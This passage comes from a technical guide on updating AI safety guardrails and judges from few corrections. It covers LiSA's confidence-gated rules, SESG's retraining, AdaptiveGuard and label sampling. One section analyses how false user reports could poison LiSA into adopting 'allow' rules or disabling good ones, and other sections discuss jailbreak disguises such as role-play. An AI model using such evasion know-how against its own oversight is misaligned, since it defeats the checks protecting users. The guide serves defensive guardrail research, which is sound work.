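Janusko and colleagues also tried giving the untrained models the human annotators' full guideline. On toxicity, Qwen 3.5 9B's agreement with people rose from −0.40 to 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All four models improved on toxicity, but the results for bias and personalization were mixed. Giving the judge the annotators' guideline requires no labels, so a developer should try it before collecting corrections.

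### How LiSA writes rules and decides when to use them

Five corrections may be enough to write a rule but too few to show that it is reliable. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps new rules out of use until some evidence supports them. It works with a guardrail that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions, such as sharing a piece of information. LiSA learns from errors that users report, without changing the guardrail model.

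At the end of each day, a stronger language model reads the new reports and writes up to three general rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". One rule in the paper permits people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. The software merges rules with similar wording to limit repetition.

A general rule can be wrong in borderline cases. LiSA therefore looks for groups of similar reported cases with opposite labels, and writes a pair of narrower rules for each group. In one example, it was acceptable to mention that a friend had attended a public lecture, but not if the event involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. LiSA lists the features that seem to distinguish the two labels, along with how many cases support each.

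For each general rule, LiSA counts confirmations (*s*) and contradictions (*c*). It uses these counts to estimate the rule's reliability, meaning how often the rule would be right on future cases. If every reliability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before counting, the distribution after counting is Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*). LiSA takes a low quantile of this distribution as its confidence in the rule, and uses the rule only if that confidence is above a threshold.

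With no contradictions, the probability that the reliability is below *x* is *x*^(*s*+1). Setting this equal to 0.10 gives the 10% quantile:

confidence = 0.10^(1/(*s* + 1))

After one confirmation, the 10% quantile of the rule's reliability is 0.10^(1/2), or about 0.32, so there is a 90% chance that the reliability is higher than that. The next table also gives the stricter 5% quantile, which Kim and colleagues used.

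| Confirmations, no contradictions | 10% quantile | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

Their threshold was 0.55, so a rule needs five confirmations if nothing contradicts it, seven if there is one contradiction, and 11 if there are three. Simple accuracy would be 100% for both one confirmation out of one and 20 out of 20.

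The narrower rules are exempt from this test because they exist to show the guardrail that similar cases have received opposite verdicts. For a new case, the software retrieves up to two general rules and two narrow ones, together with similar past cases. The guardrail's model must consider whether each rule applies before giving its verdict. If no rule qualifies, the guardrail works as it did before.

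### LiSA's results

Kim and colleagues simulated deployments on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ test whether sharing information is appropriate, and AgentHarm tests for harmful behaviour by agents. The two privacy simulations ran for ten days with 50 cases a day, and the AgentHarm simulation ran for five days with 60 cases a day. After each day the researchers tested the guardrail on separate cases, 500 for each privacy benchmark and 116 for AgentHarm.

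The researchers compared LiSA with three other ways of storing corrections. AGrail keeps a safety checklist, Synapse retrieves similar corrected cases, and ReasoningBank writes general rules. Synapse and ReasoningBank come from research on longer tasks, and the researchers had to simplify both. Their version of ReasoningBank, for example, learned only from errors, although the original also learns from successes.

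The table shows the average F1 on the final day with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail. Average F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for allowing and refusing. For the last two rows, the researchers reversed a random share of the labels in the error reports.

| Labels reversed | Guardrail alone | AGrail | Synapse | ReasoningBank | LiSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.962 |
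| 10% | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.878 | 0.882 | 0.933 |
| 20% | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.917 |

When the reports are correct, most of the improvement comes from having rules at all, since ReasoningBank already reached 0.936. LiSA's advantage is larger when some reports are wrong. LiSA also came first on all three benchmarks with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the guardrail.

The researchers then removed parts of LiSA to see which mattered. With correct reports, dropping the narrow rules lowered F1 to 0.931. Dropping the confidence test left F1 at 0.959 but roughly doubled the variation between runs. Dropping both lowered F1 to 0.925.

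The confidence test matters much more when reports are wrong. With 20% of labels reversed, LiSA scored 0.854 without the test, about the same as ReasoningBank. It scored 0.883 with a test based on simple accuracy and 0.917 with one based on the Beta quantile.

### What the simulation assumes

The simulation assumes that users report every case the guardrail gets wrong. Kim and colleagues describe this feedback as sparse, and there are indeed few reports. A guardrail that was right about four times in five would produce around 100 reports from 500 cases, but someone would have to know the right answer to all 500 to find them.

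In the running example, the judge makes 515 errors a week, including 30 missed harms. Finding every error would take 10,000 labels. A developer who labels 200 random responses would find about ten errors, and more than half the time none would be a missed harm. User reports may not reveal the missed harms either, since people have more reason to complain about being blocked than about getting the harmful answer they asked for.

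The confirmation counts are also weaker evidence than the formula implies. When the language model writes a rule from a day's reports, the rule starts with one confirmation for every report that day with the same recommended label, even if the report is about something else. If users report ten wrongly refused cases on ten different subjects, any "allow" rule written that evening starts with ten confirmations and a confidence of 0.76, and goes into use without being tested on any new cases.

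When the software merges similar rules, it adds their counts, so two rules from the same day would count the same reports twice. The rule about sharing public information had 170 confirmations, more than the total errors one would expect in a whole ten-day run. A developer who adopts the method should count each report only once, and only if it concerns the rule.

A confidence of 0.76 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often a rule will be right. This doesn't make the F1 scores wrong, because the researchers measured them on separate cases.

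### Whether examples in the prompt help

The evidence on examples is mixed. Maia Polo and colleagues found that labelled examples improved a judge only slightly. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested how well models predict the way a group of annotators will split, comparing prompts with and without examples in 75 settings. Examples improved predictions on two of the datasets and significantly worsened them on two others.

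Other changes to the prompt have equally uneven effects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could replace a human annotator, using five prompting techniques on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default technique, and in 95 with the best technique for each combination, though some of that gain probably comes from picking the best of five results.

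Retrieving examples has worked better than using a fixed list. When Nosov and colleagues removed the stored cases from MemAlign and kept only the guidelines, the judge got worse on almost every criterion. They had expected it to improve, because 50 notebooks seemed too few to contain close matches. For the handling of missing data, the gain disappeared. On a criterion where the judge had already been accurate, the average error rose from 0.062 to 0.396. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also reports that retrieving examples let Google enforce its policy against new kinds of violation within days.

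The exception was data exploration, where removing the stored examples may have helped. The experts had disagreed about those notebooks, so the examples probably contradicted each other.

Wrong labels can also hurt rules more than examples. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ReasoningBank's rules beat Synapse's examples by 0.045 when all the labels were correct, but the examples were very slightly ahead when a fifth of the labels were wrong. A wrong example misleads the judge mainly on similar cases, while a wrong rule can affect every case it covers.

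Lacey's finding that rewritten instructions did as well without examples is compatible with this. A fixed list of 15 examples mostly repeats what good instructions already contain, whereas a retrieved case may be similar enough to the new one to determine its label. A developer could reasonably write a rule for each recurring error, retrieve agreed cases for borderline outputs, and use the test set to decide whether to keep either.

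### Rules that cover too much

Suppose reviewers correct several false alarms about crime novels, and the judge's prompt gains a rule that violence in fiction is acceptable. In the running example, the rule might remove 100 of the 485 false alarms. It might also make the judge miss 10 of the 270 harmful responses it had been catching, because some users present harmful requests as stories. Specificity would rise from 95% to 96%, sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 87%, and overall agreement with people would rise by nearly a percentage point.

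The rule gains nothing if a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and it does more harm than good if a missed harm is 20 times as bad. If the reviewers rechecked the novels, they would see only improvements. A random sample of 200 responses would include about two of the 110 whose verdicts changed. The developer should instead have people label the responses on which the rule changes the judge's verdict.

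Narrower exceptions can introduce new mistakes. LiSA's program found two differences between the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the lecture story. One was the type of event, which makes sense. The other was that "Emily expressed concern" in one version and Sarah shared her growing fears in the other, which looks like an accident of wording. A rule written from a handful of cases can easily contain such accidents, so somebody should read it before it is used.

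When rules conflict, the outcome depends on the judge model. LiSA prompts the model to mark each retrieved rule as one to apply, skip or override, or as uncertain, but the model may still mark them wrongly. If the conflict comes from a policy change, deleting the old rule is safer than relying on the model to choose the new one.

The model that writes the rules matters too. LiSA's F1 was 0.962 when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, 0.941 with Gemini 3 Flash, and 0.915 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This model runs only when reports arrive and uses about 2,700 tokens per report, so there is little reason to choose a cheaper one. The model that applies the rules may matter less once it has enough examples. In one of Databricks' tests, GPT-4.1-mini started well behind GPT-5.2 but caught up after 50 examples.

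A prompt tuned to one judge model may not suit the next. Lacey cites Dropbox, which needed one to two weeks to adapt a judge's prompt to a new model by hand and one to two days with an automatic optimiser. A developer who changes the judge model should keep the corrections and test the rules again, because some rules may address mistakes the new model doesn't make.

### False and hostile reports

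LiSA's results with reversed labels are encouraging, but false reports from real users would look different. The simulation reversed labels only on cases the guardrail had got wrong. Since there are only two labels, each corrupted report agrees with the guardrail's verdict, and a developer could automatically discard such reports. Complaints about correct refusals may well be the most common false reports in practice, but the simulation includes none.

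The errors were also independent of each other, whereas an attacker's reports would all err in the same direction. At LiSA's settings, five false reports are enough to put a new "allow" rule into use if nobody contradicts it. The attack could take even fewer false reports because of how LiSA counts confirmations. On a day with nine genuine complaints about refusals, a single false one could produce a rule that starts with ten confirmations. Attackers could also disable good rules, and nine contradictions would be enough to disable one with 20 confirmations.

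A higher threshold for "allow" rules would help. If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an "allow" rule is worth following only if it is right more than 91% of the time. For the 5% quantile of its estimated accuracy to exceed that level, the rule needs 31 confirmations and no contradictions. A "refuse" rule would be worth following even if it were right only one time in ten, so a single report could be enough. LiSA lets developers set the two thresholds separately, but Kim and colleagues did not show that doing so controls the balance between missed harms and false alarms.

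Even 31 confirmations mean little if they all come from one person with 31 accounts. Developers who learn from public reports should therefore count trusted people rather than reports, and have their own staff label a case before it can support a rule. Autotune has a queue where administrators approve or reject each correction. This review takes time, but only for reported cases, and it guards against an attacker planting an "allow" rule, which could let through every request it covers.

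## Retraining a safety classifier from a few confirmed failures

A guardrail that checks every message is often a small classifier, because a large language model would be too slow or expensive. Many of these classifiers don't have a prompt where the developer can add rules, so the developer changes them by fine-tuning, which means training them further on new labelled examples. When a new kind of harm gets through, the developer may have only about 30 confirmed examples, and fine-tuning on those alone usually works badly.

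One usual remedy is to have a language model write many variants of the confirmed examples. Another is to preserve what the classifier has already learned, either by changing only a few of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or by mixing old training data with the new.

### Why 30 examples are too few

A classifier with a billion parameters can fit 30 examples in many ways. If every harmful example mentions a casino and no harmless one does, the classifier can label all 30 correctly by flagging the word "casino". If it learns that rule, it will block questions that mention casinos, even ones about treating gambling addiction, and pass betting schemes that don't use the word.

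The result of retraining also depends on chance. According to *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020), repeating the same training with a different random seed often produces a very different model, and sometimes a useless one. *Few-Shot Cross-Lingual Stance Detection with Sentiment-Based Pre-Training* (2021) trained models on 32 examples to recognise whether a text supports or opposes something. Their F1 scores had an average standard deviation of 3.5 points, which reached 8.9 on one dataset.

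*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) argues that small datasets alone don't explain this instability, and that better training settings remove much of it. Still, a developer should repeat the training with several seeds before attributing a gain of two or three points to the new labels.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, found that small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labels on average to match large models that had only a prompt. The small models needed significantly more labels for tasks with two possible answers, such as most safety verdicts.

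Fine-tuning can also cause forgetting. If the new examples all concern gambling, nothing in them stops the classifier from getting worse at recognising malware.

### Expanding one example into a thousand

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a study with several Anthropic co-authors, tested the first remedy on six kinds of attack. The researchers gave a language model one successful attack of each kind and had it write 1,000 variants in the same style, asking for different harmful things. They then fine-tuned a guardrail on the variants and harmless requests.

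After fine-tuning on repeated copies of the original attacks, the guardrail still let through about 12% of new attacks, compared with about 1.3% after fine-tuning on the same amount of data with the variants. The guardrail's threshold was set to keep its refusal rate at the original level, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more requests overall. Putting the most similar examples in the guardrail's prompt reduced successful attacks less than fine-tuning did.

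The guardrail cut the success rate of attacks like the ones it had seen by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions by a factor of more than 15.

Generated examples can differ from real traffic in ways that are hard to notice. *BARRED* (2026) warns that language models tend to write the same typical cases over and over. *Fence* (2026) proposes using a second model to distinguish generated examples from real ones, so that the developer can improve the generator.

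### How SESG updates a guardrail

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in production. The system, Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG), updates a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Two of the authors work for Sangfor and the lead author was an intern there, so the paper is partly a vendor's account of its own product.

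A round starts when Sangfor's security staff confirm that harmful requests are getting past the guardrail. Some of these requests put a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, such as role-play. Others are plainly worded but concern a harm the guardrail was never trained on, such as helping people gamble. The staff collect at least 30 examples and describe what counts as harmful and what doesn't.

To find plainly worded harms that nobody has reported, SESG also scores live traffic for novelty. It converts each conversation into a vector that represents its meaning and compares it with the ten nearest training examples:

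novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the ten nearest examples

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A conversation's novelty is 1 minus its average similarity to its ten neighbours, so an average of 0.7 gives a novelty of 0.3. SESG keeps conversations whose novelty is above the 99th percentile for the training examples, then groups similar ones. Once a group has 30 members, staff decide whether it is a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

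This would be slow for a small service. If a new harm made up 0.1% of the running example's 10,000 weekly responses, a group would need at least three weeks to reach 30. In practice, reports of new categories come mainly from Sangfor's customers.

Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new disguise, they derive rewriting rules from the 30 examples and apply the rules to requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that staff have already labelled. Each rewritten request keeps its original label. For a new category, the models imitate the 30 examples and also write harmless requests on the same subject, so that the guardrail can't classify requests correctly by subject alone.

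A language model checks every label against the staff's description and sends bad examples back for rewriting. SESG also checks the whole batch. A batch for a new disguise, for example, must cover all ten of Sangfor's harm categories.

Next, SESG runs the deployed guardrail eight times on each example. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong even once, or if its average confidence is 80% or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples. For the class that the guardrail handles better, harmful or harmless, SESG also adds half as many easy examples as there are hard ones. For the other class, it adds a quarter as many.

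In the gambling round, the original guardrail missed 57% of the harmful test cases. The published totals imply about 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard harmless ones, to which SESG added about 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones. Adding the easy examples lowered the harmful share from 73% to about 69%, still above the 50% in the original batch. The resulting training set therefore emphasizes harmful content, which the guardrail tended to miss.

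SESG then retrains all the parameters, starting from the original base model and using the data kept from every round. Replaying the old data limits forgetting, and starting from the base model means that a discarded round has no effect on later ones. What happens next depends on the new model's F1 scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

- If it scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates more data.
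- If it scores at least 95 and has lost no more than five points on any earlier threat, it is ready for release.
- Otherwise, SESG adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed harms more than false alarms, and tests the model again.

After a second failure, SESG hands the threat to staff. The five-point limit applies only to the change from the previous model, so small losses could add up over several rounds. A developer who copies this rule should also set a minimum score for each threat.

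### What six rounds achieved

Ming and colleagues report six rounds in detail, three for new disguises and three for new categories of harm. The table gives the F1 scores on each threat's test set.

| Threat | Original guardrail | After its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style of language | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
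| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Symbolic notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

After retraining, the guardrail still detected earlier threats almost as well as before. Its average F1 on six public benchmarks of general screening rose from 85.3 to 86.8. The score on one benchmark fell by four points in the fourth round but had mostly recovered by the sixth.

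Most rounds took about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm the failure and prepare the examples, five to generate data, three to check and rebalance it, and six to train the model. The two rounds that needed reinforcement learning took 24 hours. Sangfor's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, SESG closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios. The exception was an attack in languages that the generating models handled poorly.

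The real improvement is probably smaller than the table shows. Ming and colleagues say they built the test sets from harmful requests the guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had blocked, plus some harmless cases written by staff. That description can't fit every case, since the original guardrail caught 97% of the harmful role-play requests, but choosing known failures still lowers the "before" score.

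They also compare the test scores with the release threshold of 95, which suggests that the same cases were used to decide whether to release each model. The set for dangerous safety advice has only 56 harmless cases, so the true false-alarm rate could be 5% even if the classifier raised no false alarms on them.

Other developers' guardrails scored lower on all six sets, but nobody had taught them Sangfor's rules.

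Three further sets, based on published attacks, contain only harmful requests, so a guardrail that blocked everything would score 100. The final scores convert to 89%, 94% and 86% of attacks caught, up from 60%, 70% and 56%. This is good evidence that the guardrail learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own traffic, but these sets can't measure false alarms.

The rebalancing saved training data more clearly than it improved accuracy:

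| Training data for the new threat | Gambling: examples | Gambling: F1 | Role-play: examples | Role-play: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 4,000 | 97.3 | 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 90.1 | 1,674 | 89.4 |
| SESG's balance | 2,740 | 98.6 | 2,235 | 98.4 |
| Reversed balance | 2,980 | 94.0 | 2,368 | 97.3 |

On gambling, the classifier retrained with SESG's balance made 10 errors on 756 test cases, compared with 19 for the one retrained on the whole batch, but this difference could come from the random seed. Dropping the easy examples hurt performance much more, so a developer shouldn't retrain only on failures.

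The reinforcement learning stage raised F1 on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4 and improved the scores on all four earlier threats. But the score on symbolic notation, which the guardrail had not yet been trained on, fell from 73.2 to 68.7, so training that improves results on known threats can worsen them on new ones.

### How one wrong label spreads

For a new category, SESG expands 30 confirmed examples into about 2,000 harmful ones, or about 67 from each. If one of the 30 is actually a legitimate question about card-game odds for a statistics class, about 67 examples wrongly labeled harmful will train the guardrail to block such questions. If the deployed guardrail correctly allows these examples, its verdicts will differ from their labels, so SESG will classify them all as hard and keep them.

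The label check may help. If the staff's description treats academic questions as acceptable and the check removes 80% of the 67 bad examples, about 13 remain. But if the description wrongly treats academic questions as unacceptable, all 67 will pass the check. The test set won't expose the mistake if the same staff labelled it using the same description. Generating 4,000 examples adds variety but no new human judgement about where the line should be.

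In the running example, if 1% of the acceptable responses were to such questions, a guardrail that learned to block those questions would cause 97 extra false alarms a week.

If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 30 is wrong. If two people labelled the examples separately and resolved any disagreements by discussion, that chance would fall to about 7%, assuming that their mistakes are independent and that discussion always produces the correct label. The real chance is higher, because people often make the same mistake on borderline cases. But a second set of 30 labels would add only about half an hour to a 16-hour round.

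A wrong label among the 30 matters less for a new disguise, because the training labels come from the existing pool. The main risk is that rewriting a harmful request makes it harmless, so its old label is now wrong. A mistake in one rewriting rule could affect hundreds of examples.

### AdaptiveGuard's smaller updates

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried updating a small number of their guardrail's parameters, without generating variants or replaying old data. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service assistant. Their guardrail uses GPT-2, an old language model with only 137 million parameters.

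AdaptiveGuard looks for unfamiliar prompts by taking a vector from inside the model and measuring how far it is from the average safe training prompt and the average unsafe one:

distance = √[(v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ)]

Here v is the prompt's vector, μ is the average for the class, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction. A gap between v and μ adds more to the distance in directions where the training prompts vary little. If the smaller of the two distances is above the 99th percentile for training prompts, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as unfamiliar.

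The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 disguised harmful prompts of ten types and 954 ordinary ones. It found 95.5% of the disguised prompts, and 96.8% of its detections were right. That implies about 33 false detections, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 100 were a disguised attack, 10,000 prompts would produce about 95 correct detections and 340 false ones. The update experiments used only correct detections, so a developer would need people to label the detected prompts before training on them.

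The updates use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each original table of weights W unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin tables:

new weights = W + BA

A typical table of weights W in GPT-2 is 768 by 768, so it contains 589,824 numbers. At AdaptiveGuard's settings, B and A together contain 49,152. Training changes only B and A, which limits how much it can overwrite what the model has already learned.

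When the guardrail was reset before each type of attack, AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, each using one prompt, though the slowest type took 38. The researchers then updated a single guardrail on all ten types in sequence. It caught every test prompt when it used all the updates, and 98% on average when training on each type stopped early. But they tested each type only after its own updates, so the results don't show whether learning the tenth type damaged detection of the first.

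They measured forgetting on the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. F1 stayed at about 85% and varied by at most 0.4 points. When they updated all the parameters instead, the guardrail still caught every attack, but F1 was only 80%.

A guardrail that marked all 954 prompts unsafe would also have an F1 of about 80%, if the score is for the unsafe class. Full fine-tuning had therefore probably taught the guardrail to block nearly everything. Every update and every test of detection used a harmful prompt, so nothing in that part of the experiment discouraged this. LoRA did better, but its 85% is only five points above the score for blocking everything. Developers should include harmless prompts in both the updates and the tests.

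Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on Sangfor's six threats. It scored 92 to 95 on the disguises, but only 19 on false claims about territory and 70 on dangerous safety advice. Prompts in those two categories looked ordinary, so the detector never flagged them and the guardrail never updated. Although the comparison comes from a competitor, this weakness follows from AdaptiveGuard's design.

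### Retraining on the classifier's own verdicts

When inputs change gradually, a developer may be able to retrain a classifier without new human labels. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of labelled prompts, then retrained it every week for nine months using its own outputs as labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of attacks, the same share as when it was retrained with human labels for every prompt. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%.

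The first month supplied roughly 2,400 labels if the prompts arrived evenly. The detector caught 99.8% of attacks when it started with a month of labels, and 97.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, when it started with only a week. Retraining on only the half of the data it was least certain about also reduced detection, much as using only hard examples did for SESG.

The method failed on two kinds of automated attack that were missing from the training data. Of the attacks that had produced harmful responses, the detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. Retraining the detector on its own verdicts would have trained it to treat most of the attacks it missed as harmless, so new kinds of attack still need human confirmation.

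### When to retrain and when to change the prompt

Retraining makes most sense when traffic is heavy or users are waiting for the verdict. In tests by Yang and colleagues, AdaptiveGuard took 0.01 seconds per prompt and an eight-billion-parameter guardrail took 1.1 seconds. If each machine processes one prompt at a time, ten million prompts a day would require about one machine running all day for AdaptiveGuard and 127 for the slower guardrail. The slower guardrail could check the running example's 10,000 weekly responses in about three hours, so speed is little reason to retrain there unless the slower guardrail delays users.

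Changing the prompt or the stored cases takes only minutes, while even SESG needs 16 hours and eight powerful graphics processors. The quicker changes are therefore better for urgent fixes and for rules that may soon change.

A prompt rule is also easier to undo than retraining. A developer can reverse the latest retraining by restoring the previous model, but if the developer discovers a wrong label three rounds later, restoring the old model would also undo the later improvements. The developer would have to remove that label's variants from the training data and retrain, which requires a record of which confirmed example each variant came from.

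When a serious failure occurs in a busy service, the developer can use a prompted judge with a new rule to check suspicious requests while the classifier is being retrained. The developer can remove the rule once the new classifier passes its release tests.

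## Choosing which outputs people should label next

Labels on outputs the judge got wrong usually improve it most. In the running example, the judge errs on about 5% of outputs, so labeling 200 random outputs finds about ten errors. A developer can find several times as many by choosing which outputs people label. But the chosen outputs don't represent the week's traffic, so a harm rate calculated directly from them will be wrong.

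### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

If people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs drawn at random, about 18% of the sample will be harmful, six times the true rate. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each labelled output as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A flagged output had a chance of 100 in 755, so it counts as 7.55 outputs. An unflagged one had a chance of 100 in 9,245, so it counts as 92.45. Over many such samples, people find an average of 35.8 harmful flagged outputs and 0.32 harmful unflagged ones, so the weighted harm rate averages

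(35.8 × 7.55 + 0.32 × 92.45) / 10,000 ≈ (270 + 30) / 10,000 = 3%

With two groups, the weighted estimate is the same as the stratified estimate, and it is just as imprecise when missed harms are rare. But weighting is more flexible because every output can have its own chance of selection. The software has to record that chance when it draws the sample, and the chance can't be zero. If the developer labels only the 100 outputs with scores closest to 0.5, the other 9,900 have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for that.

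### What flags and complaints leave out

If people read all 755 flagged outputs and nothing else, they will know the judge's precision exactly but learn nothing about the 30 harmful responses it passed. Their results would be the same if the judge had passed 300 harmful responses, which would make the true harm rate 5.7%.

If people review only flagged outputs, the judge also learns to flag less, because the only errors they can find are false alarms. Updating the judge on those errors may also remove some correct flags. Nobody then reviews the harmful responses it misses, so the developer sees precision rise but can't see that sensitivity has fallen.

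User complaints rarely reveal missed harms, and the developer can't weight them because their chance of selection is unknown. They are more useful as leads for finding similar outputs, which the developer can then randomly sample for people to label.

### Rules for finding the judge's errors

Uncertainty sampling picks outputs with scores close to 0.5. In the score bands used earlier to set the threshold, 1,085 outputs score between 0.3 and 0.7, and the judge is wrong about 350 of them, or 32%, which is six times the error rate in a random sample. However, 335 of these errors are false alarms, and only 3.2% of the outputs in this range are harmful, hardly more than in ordinary traffic. The judge's raw scores run too high, so a score of 0.5 means far less than an even chance of harm. Outputs scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 are closer to an even chance, with 35% of them harmful. A developer who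 wants harmful borderline cases should therefore convert the scores to probabilities before sampling.

Uncertainty sampling never finds the harmful outputs that the judge passes with a very low score, but a second judge may find some of them. Suppose a stronger model reads the 9,245 unflagged outputs and flags 20 of the 30 harmful ones and 2% of the acceptable ones, or 204 in all. A random 50 of those 204 would contain about five harmful outputs, whereas a random 50 of all 9,245 would have an 85% chance of containing none. Sampling from the 204 would still leave out the ten harmful outputs that both judges miss, and that number would probably be higher if the two judges were similar.

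Both rules can select many near-copies. If one jailbreak accounts for 60 of the 100 most uncertain outputs, people will label much the same mistake 60 times. Diversity sampling avoids this by grouping outputs by meaning and taking some from each group. A developer can combine diversity and uncertainty sampling by labelling the most uncertain outputs in each group.

The developer can also look for similar outputs that received opposite verdicts. To do this, the developer clusters the flagged outputs and the passed outputs separately, finds where the clusters overlap, and has people label pairs from the overlap. If the judge flags one output about medicine doses and passes another that is nearly identical, either one verdict is wrong or the small difference matters, and the labels show which. This method can't help on a subject where the judge passes everything, because there are no flagged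 outputs to pair.

### What OpenAI and Google gained

OpenAI's 2022 moderation system combined several of these rules. According to Markov and colleagues, the latest classifier scored a large random draw of traffic. OpenAI then selected some samples for labelling at random, some that scored above a threshold in a harm category, and some with scores closest to 0.5. To stop the largest groups from dominating, it sampled in proportion to the square root of each group's size. With one group of 10,000 samples and another of 100, this would raise the smaller group's share from 1% to about 9%.

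The researchers compared this mixture with purely random selection over three rounds, starting from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 samples, people labelled about 2,000 of them, and the researchers retrained the classifier. About 40% of the samples chosen by the mixture were harmful, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The gain was largest for hateful content with threats, whose share rose 22-fold, from 0.03% to 0.67%. At those rates, 2,000 samples would include about 13 such cases if chosen by the mixture, and usually one or none if chosen at random. The classifier trained on the mixture's samples also improved more in every category than the one trained on random samples.

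A smaller service can't expect to find as many rare cases. If a harm makes up 0.03% of traffic, the 10,000 weekly responses in the running example contain only three cases, and no search method can find more.

OpenAI also chose which existing labels to check. For each category, auditors reread ten samples that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the classifier rated more than 50% likely to be harmful. This finds far more mistakes than rereading random samples, but it can't reveal harms that both the annotators and the classifier missed. To find wrong labels in the training data, the researchers split the data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They audited a random portion of the samples where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of those labels were wrong, people relabelled all the samples where the two differed.

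The title of a post by Google Research (2025) on its ads-safety work claims a much larger reduction, a 10,000-fold cut in training data. According to a summary by blogger joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, the experiments replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert ones. Over five or six rounds, the experts labelled examples near the decision boundary, where the models struggled. A 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts improved by 55% to 65%.

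These experiments cut the number of labels by a factor of roughly 220 to 400, and the 10,000-fold figure is the most that Google achieved in production. At 50 to 75 expert labels per round, even a small team could try the method. Google changed the labellers at the same time, so it is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from choosing the examples well. Experts' labels should bring a model closer to experts' judgements even on random examples. If the same experts also labelled 450 random examples, the two effects could be separated. The percentage gain also depends on the starting point, since a 60% gain could mean a rise in agreement from 0.2 to 0.32 or from 0.5 to 0.8.

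### Sampling by expected error

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, show how to target labels and still get an unbiased estimate. They extend prediction-powered inference to outputs with unequal chances of selection:

harm rate = average over all outputs of [judge verdict + (human label − judge verdict) / chance of selection]

Labels and verdicts are 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable, and the second term is zero for outputs that nobody labelled. The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the judge is, as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of being labelled. If those chances are all equal, the estimate is the same as the untuned prediction-powered estimate.

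The chances of selection do affect the margin of error. Write H for the harm rate, *n* for the number of outputs, and E for the probability that the judge is wrong about an output. Then

variance = [H(1 − H) + average of E × (1/chance − 1)] / *n*

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is lowest when each output's chance of selection is proportional to √E. An output that the judge is four times as likely to get wrong should therefore have twice the chance. The table applies this rule to 200 labels in the running example.

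| Score | Outputs | Judge wrong | Labels | Outputs each label counts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 230 | 17% | 18 | 12 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 170 | 65% | 26 | 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 355 | 94% | 66 | 5 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 730 | 2.1% | 20 | 36 |
| Below 0.3 | 8,515 | 0.18% | 69 | 124 |

The 95% margin of error is ±1.4 points, compared with ±3.1 if every output has the same chance of being labeled. If the developer also replaces the judge's verdicts with well-calibrated probabilities, the margin falls to about ±1.0.

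These figures assume that the developer already knows how often the judge errs in each band. They are also nominal, because the 69 outputs labeled in the lowest band include no harmful ones 89% of the time. If they include one, it adds 1.2 points to the estimated harm rate.

Zrnic and Candès report that the method can save over 80% of the labels required when sampling at random without a model. They tested it on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, so the savings on rare harms could be quite different.

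### When the judge's confidence is misleading

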